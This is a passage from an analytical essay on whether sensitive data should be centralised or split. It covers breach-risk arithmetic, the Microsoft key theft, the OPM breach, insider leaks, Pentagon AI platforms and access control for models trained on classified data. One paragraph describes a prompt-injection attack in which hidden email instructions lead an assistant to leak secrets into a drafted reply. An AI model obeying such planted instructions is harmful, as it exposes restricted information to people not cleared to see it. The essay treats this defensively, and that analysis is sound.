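| Chance of losing all ten million records | 1% | practically zero |

The single store has fewer breaches and loses fewer records on average. The ten stores do better only if one huge breach is much worse than several small ones. Suppose the harm from a breach of n records is proportional to nᵃ. A breach of ten times as many records then does ten times the harm if a is 1, and 100 times the harm if a is 2.

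Take the harm from losing one million records as one unit. The expected harm is then 0.01 × 10ᵃ for the single store and 10 × 0.03 = 0.3 for the ten stores. The ten stores do better when

10ᵃ > 30, or a > log₁₀ 30 ≈ 1.48

Splitting the data is worthwhile if losing ten million records at once is more than 30 times as bad as losing one million.

For stolen payment cards, a is probably below 1, because banks cancel most of the cards before thieves can use them. For intelligence records, a may be closer to 2, because much of their value comes from connections between records, and n records form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. The calculation also treats separate breaches as unrelated. If the same attacker collected the records from every breach in a year, the threshold would rise slightly, to about 1.52.

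The result depends more on how much safer the single store is. If its size attracted stronger attackers and doubled its yearly risk to 2%, the threshold would fall to 1.18. At 3%, the single store would lose as many records on average as the ten small ones combined, and splitting would be better for any value of a above 1.

### One key for every store

The example also assumes that the ten stores fail independently, but in practice they may share a login system or an administrator. Let s be the yearly chance that an attacker gets something that opens all ten. Their expected harm becomes

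s × 10ᵃ + (1 − s) × 0.3

If s is 0.5%, splitting helps only when a is above 1.78. If s is 1% or more, splitting never helps, because the organisation is at least as likely to lose everything as with one store, and it can also suffer smaller breaches.

In 2023, hackers linked to China used a single stolen key to read the email of more than 500 people at 22 organisations. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), a US government investigation, the victims included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and the US ambassador to China. The hackers downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

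When someone logs in to Microsoft's email service, Microsoft issues a digital pass and signs it with a secret key. The mail server lets in anyone whose pass has a valid signature, so the hackers who stole the key could make their own passes. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw made the server accept it for company and government accounts too. The hackers could therefore open "essentially any" account on the service, anywhere in the world.

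Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and meant to retire it in March 2021. After a large outage that year, the company stopped replacing such keys by hand, and it had no automatic system for replacing them. Microsoft investigated 46 possible explanations for the theft, but when the board finished its review, the company still didn't know how the hackers had got the key.

The board's recommendations would make s smaller. Cloud companies can give each customer a separate key, replace keys automatically every month or so, and keep a database of the passes they have issued so that the server can reject forged ones. At least one major cloud company was already using each of these measures.

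The State Department, not Microsoft, detected the break-in, using an alert its staff had written and nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi". The alert relied on detailed logs that came only with a more expensive licence. The Commerce Department didn't have that licence and could not review what the hackers had done. Every customer should have had the same logs, which is an argument for uniform monitoring. But the case also shows the value of letting customers watch their own data, since the central provider may miss an attack.

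### The files of 21.5 million people

The US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, kept background checks on people who had applied for security clearances or sensitive jobs. In 2015 it announced that hackers had stolen the records of 21.5 million people. According to Dark Reading's *OPM*, 19.7 million of them had applied for checks, and the rest were spouses or other members of their households. The files covered applicants' health, finances, families and past jobs, and some included interview notes. CBS News described the attack as "widely blamed on China's government".

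Such a collection can expose people who aren't in it. A foreign intelligence service could compare the stolen records with a list of staff at a US embassy. Anyone listed as a diplomat who had no State Department record might work for the CIA, which kept its own files. The Washington Post reported in 2015 that the CIA had pulled officers out of Beijing as a precaution.

OPM had a large store of data but lacked the strong defences that are supposed to come with one. The Intercept (2016) reported that the agency spent $2 million on cybersecurity in 2015, a small fraction of what other federal agencies spent. That is about nine cents for each person in the stolen files. A House committee blamed the agency's leaders for neglecting basic measures such as strong multi-factor login, despite years of warnings from its inspector general, according to Biometric Update's *House oversight committee OPM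 breach report calls for zero trust model*.

Nextgov's *Congressional Probe Says OPM Hackers Arrived in 2012* (2016) describes four thefts of OPM data. The hackers first took manuals, then copied the background checks in July and August 2014. In December they took 4.2 million personnel records from a data centre at the Interior Department, and in March 2015 they took 5.6 million fingerprints, which can't be replaced like passwords. Keeping the personnel records in another department's data centre did not protect them because the two networks were connected. Better monitoring could have prevented the last two thefts.

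### Insiders with too much access

Edward Snowden and Jack Teixeira were insiders who leaked US secrets. Snowden, an NSA contractor who had worked as a system administrator, gave journalists classified documents in 2013. The House Intelligence Committee later estimated that he had copied 1.5 million documents, a figure his defenders dispute. Teixeira maintained computer networks for an Air National Guard intelligence unit in Massachusetts. In 2022 and 2023 he posted secret documents, including some about the war in Ukraine, in a Discord chat group. He received a 15-year prison sentence in 2024.

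Teixeira had a Top Secret clearance, but he didn't need to read reports on Ukraine to keep a network running. An Air Force investigation found that some of his superiors knew he was looking at intelligence unrelated to his job and did not report all they knew.

The damage insiders can do depends more on how many records each person can reach than on how many stores hold the data. Suppose 10,000 people use a collection of ten million records, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of leaking every record they can reach. If everyone can reach all the records, the expected loss is one million records a year. If each person can reach only a tenth, it falls to 100,000. Strict permissions in a single store could achieve the same reduction as separate stores. Administrators are the hardest to restrict because they often need broad access.

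Restricting access to data also has drawbacks. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the 9/11 Commission criticised US agencies for failing to share information that might have helped them uncover the plot. An analyst who can read only a tenth of the reports may miss a connection to the rest.

### The Pentagon's shared platforms

The Pentagon is moving much of its AI work onto shared platforms. In a January 2026 memo, the Navy made GenAI.mil its required generative AI platform for controlled unclassified information and gave Navy organisations until 30 April to switch, according to Military Times' *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform* (2026). A single platform should be easier to monitor than dozens of separate tools.

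The Pentagon limits what a breach of GenAI.mil could expose by keeping classified information off it. Navy guidance also forbids users from entering personal or health data. But with 1.7 million users, some will probably break the rules. If one user in a thousand entered a file of personal data each month, the platform would receive about 20,000 such files a year.

GenAI.mil also becomes a more valuable target as it becomes more useful. The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used it to write a complete operations order for an exercise. Nine writers finished in six weeks, whereas a much larger staff would normally need six to nine months. Users have to give the system details of a plan to get help writing it, and an attacker might find those details in the logs. Users have also created more than 100,000 custom AI agents on the platform, and the Pentagon wants to extend it to higher classification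 levels, as Edwards reported. At those levels, the same kind of breach would do much more damage.

A central platform can also be so restrictive that people avoid it. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), an unnamed US official said that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much work as four hours on government systems. The official did not describe taking government data home. But when the outside tool is so much better, some staff will be tempted to take data home, and each one who does creates another copy the Pentagon can't protect.

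Classified work is done on other systems, such as Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources to help find targets. According to Vincent, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters that relying on a single AI model had been a mistake. But if several models work on the same data, a flaw in any of them could expose it.

### Training on classified data

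In March 2026, MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon was discussing whether to let companies such as OpenAI and xAI train military versions of their models on classified data. Until then, models on classified networks could read secret documents but had not been trained on them. According to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, training would take place in accredited data centres. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with a clearance. The Pentagon planned to test the training first on unclassified data, such as commercial satellite images.

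These precautions would help keep the data from outsiders, but a model trained on several compartments could still reveal secrets to its own users. In *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026), former CIA analyst Brian Raymond gives the example of an analyst who works on Iraq and has no reason to read reports from secret agents in Asia. If the analyst's AI model had trained on those reports, the analyst might be able to ask for the agents' real names. Raymond now runs a company that prepares documents for secure AI systems, so he has a commercial interest in the problem.

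A database can check an analyst's permissions before it releases a report, but a model's weights have no separate parts to restrict. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) calls it nearly impossible to separate restricted knowledge cleanly from general abilities without making the model worse.

The owner could train the model to refuse questions from people without the right permissions. But *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) warns that models can seem to respect such limits and then fail on real data or detailed rules. Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025) point out in *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* that a filter on the model's answers cannot detect whether an answer came from training data that the user is not allowed to see. A model can also paraphrase a secret, so a search for exact wording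 would miss it.

Differential privacy adds noise during training to provide a mathematical guarantee. In its simplest form, adding or removing one record can change the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, where ε is a number the developer chooses. For a group of k records, the factor can be as large as e^(kε). If ε is 0.5, this limit is about 1.6 for one report, 150 for ten, and more than 10²¹ for 100. The method can therefore hide a single report but not a whole compartment. According to Bhatt and colleagues, adding enough noise to strengthen the protection would ruin the model's usefulness.

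Bhatt and colleagues at Microsoft instead propose letting people use a fine-tuned model only if they have permission to read every document used to fine-tune it. This rule prevents the model from giving them anything they could not already read, as long as the permissions are correct.

But under this rule, a model trained on many compartments would have very few users. If each analyst had an independent 50% chance of being cleared for any one compartment, only about one in 1,000 could use a model trained on ten. The owner has to choose between training on more documents and serving more people. Microsoft's software looks for a group of users and a set of documents they can all read, where the number of users multiplied by the number of documents is large. For example, 600 people who can all read the same 2,000 reports give a product of 1.2 million, while 40 people who can all read the same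 5,000 give 200,000. The software would select the first group, although an intelligence agency might get more value from the second.

### Sharing data without opening it to everyone

The table compares five ways to use sensitive data with less risk. The ratings are a judgement based on how each method works.

| Method | Protection if a hacker takes over the central system | Protection against users who ask for too much |
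|---|---|---|
| Permission-checked retrieval | Low | High, if the labels are right |
| A separate model for each compartment | Medium, if the models are on separate systems | High |
| Federated learning | High for the original data | None by itself |
| Zero trust | Medium | High, if the login system is sound |
| Data room | Low | Medium; depends on what may leave |

Permission-checked retrieval keeps secrets out of the model's weights and searches only the documents that the Iraq analyst may read. German explains that the system can delete the question and answer after the session, but an agency trying to catch leakers like Snowden would want to keep a log.

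The system also has to account for who else will see the answer. If Alice asks an assistant to draft a reply to Bob and the search checks only her permissions, the draft might contain a secret that Bob isn't allowed to see. Bob could try to cause this by hiding instructions in his original email. Bhatt and colleagues found that such an attack can work even when a person reviews both messages.

Retrieval also depends on correct classification labels. In October 2026 the Pentagon announced a pilot programme that will use AI to help manage classification (Lawrence, 2026, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*). The AI could correct old mistakes, but it could also make new ones quickly. If it gave 0.1% of ten million documents too low a label, 10,000 documents would become available to the wrong people.

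Fine-tuning a separate model for each compartment avoids mixing secrets, but users may have access to several compartments, and 20 compartments have more than a million possible combinations. *SecureLLM* (2024) proposes training one add-on per compartment and combining those a user has permission for, so 20 would be enough. Combining them well is difficult because a question may require facts from two compartments, and no single add-on has learned both. *Permit* (2026) notes that separate add-ons are also hard to scale to detailed, layered permissions.

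In federated learning, the data stays where it is and the training moves. Suppose three allied navies want to train a model to recognise ships without showing one another their images. Each navy trains a copy of the model on its own images and sends the new weights to a coordinator. The coordinator averages them, giving more influence to navies with more images:

w = Σ (nₖ / n) × wₖ

Here nₖ is the number of images navy k has, wₖ is its value for a given weight, and n is the total number of images. If the navies have 6,000, 3,000 and 1,000 images and their values for one weight are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, the new value is 0.57. The coordinator sends the result back to the navies, and the process repeats.

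With federated learning, a thief who breaks into the coordinator finds no training images there. But in some experiments, researchers have reconstructed training images from the updates that participants send, and a dishonest navy could poison the shared model. Federated learning also doesn't restore need-to-know limits, because the finished model has learned from everybody's data. And every participant needs a copy of the weights, which gives thieves more places to steal them.

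Zero trust means checking every request, even one from inside the network. It might have stopped the OPM hackers from moving on to the Interior Department's data centre, and the House committee recommended it after the breach. But a zero-trust system still needs a way to tell real logins from forged ones. The forged passes in the Microsoft case had valid signatures, so checking only the signature on each request would still have let the hackers in.

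### Ukraine's data room

In a data room, developers bring their models to the data instead of each receiving a copy. Ukraine announced one, Brave1 Dataroom, on 20 January 2026 (Hubina, 2026, *Ukraine launches platform for testing AI models based on frontline data*). It runs on Palantir's software and started with ordinary and thermal images of aerial targets, including the Shahed attack drones that Russia uses against Ukraine. *Ministry of Defence launches Brave1 Dataroom*, by the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, explains that Ukrainian defence companies have to pass a security check before they can use the images to train interceptor drones.

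More than 100 companies now have access to Ukraine's Brave1 Dataroom, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*. If each company received its own copy of the data and had an independent 1% chance of a breach per year, the chance of at least one breach per year would be 63%. A data room avoids those copies only if the companies cannot download the images. A spy in one company could still look at whatever that company may use, so the ministry would also have to limit and record what each company sees.

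The trained models have to leave the room because a drone can't use a model that stays in a data centre. A model may contain traces of the images, and someone who has a copy can find out which targets it recognises poorly. In its announcements, the ministry doesn't explain how it checks models before they leave. Ukraine also offers foreign companies the chance to train models on millions of labelled frames from combat flights, through a programme called Avengers Labs. This means more people can help, but also that more people could leak something.

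Ukraine has a good reason to accept more risk than a country at peace. Russia changes its drones often, so images that would help a developer this month may be of little use next year. If Ukraine waited for a perfectly secure system, the data might lose much of its value in the meantime.

### Why weights need fewer copies

An organisation can divide ten million records among ten stores so that a thief who breaks into one gets only a tenth of them. Keeping ten copies of a model's weights doesn't limit the loss in this way, because each copy is complete. If each copy has an independent 1% chance of being stolen in a year, the chance that a thief gets the whole model is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%, compared with 1% for a single copy. If the ten stores are smaller and have weaker defences, so that the chance is 3% each, the total rises to 26%.

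The owner could split one copy of the model, storing different layers at different sites. A thief who stole a few layers would not have a working model. But the sites would have to exchange data for every token, which would slow the model down and make it depend on every connection. Splitting works better for the key to an encrypted backup. The owner can divide the key among five people so that any three can restore it together but any two learn nothing useful.

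One copy is too few if the model has to keep working after a fire or a missile strike. Suppose each site has a 1% yearly chance of being destroyed and a 1% yearly chance of theft. Adding a second copy at an independent site reduces the chance of losing both from 1% to 0.01%, but raises the chance of theft to about 2%. That is probably a good trade for a headquarters that depends on the model. A tenth copy would add almost nothing to reliability but would give thieves another target.

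Models fine-tuned on secret data need both kinds of protection, since their weights can reveal some of the records they trained on. An armed force could keep a few copies of one general model and store what the model learns from each compartment in a small add-on file that only people cleared for that compartment could use. If the general model is open-weight, the add-on is the part worth guarding. It is also much easier to steal than the model, because it is perhaps a hundredth of the size.
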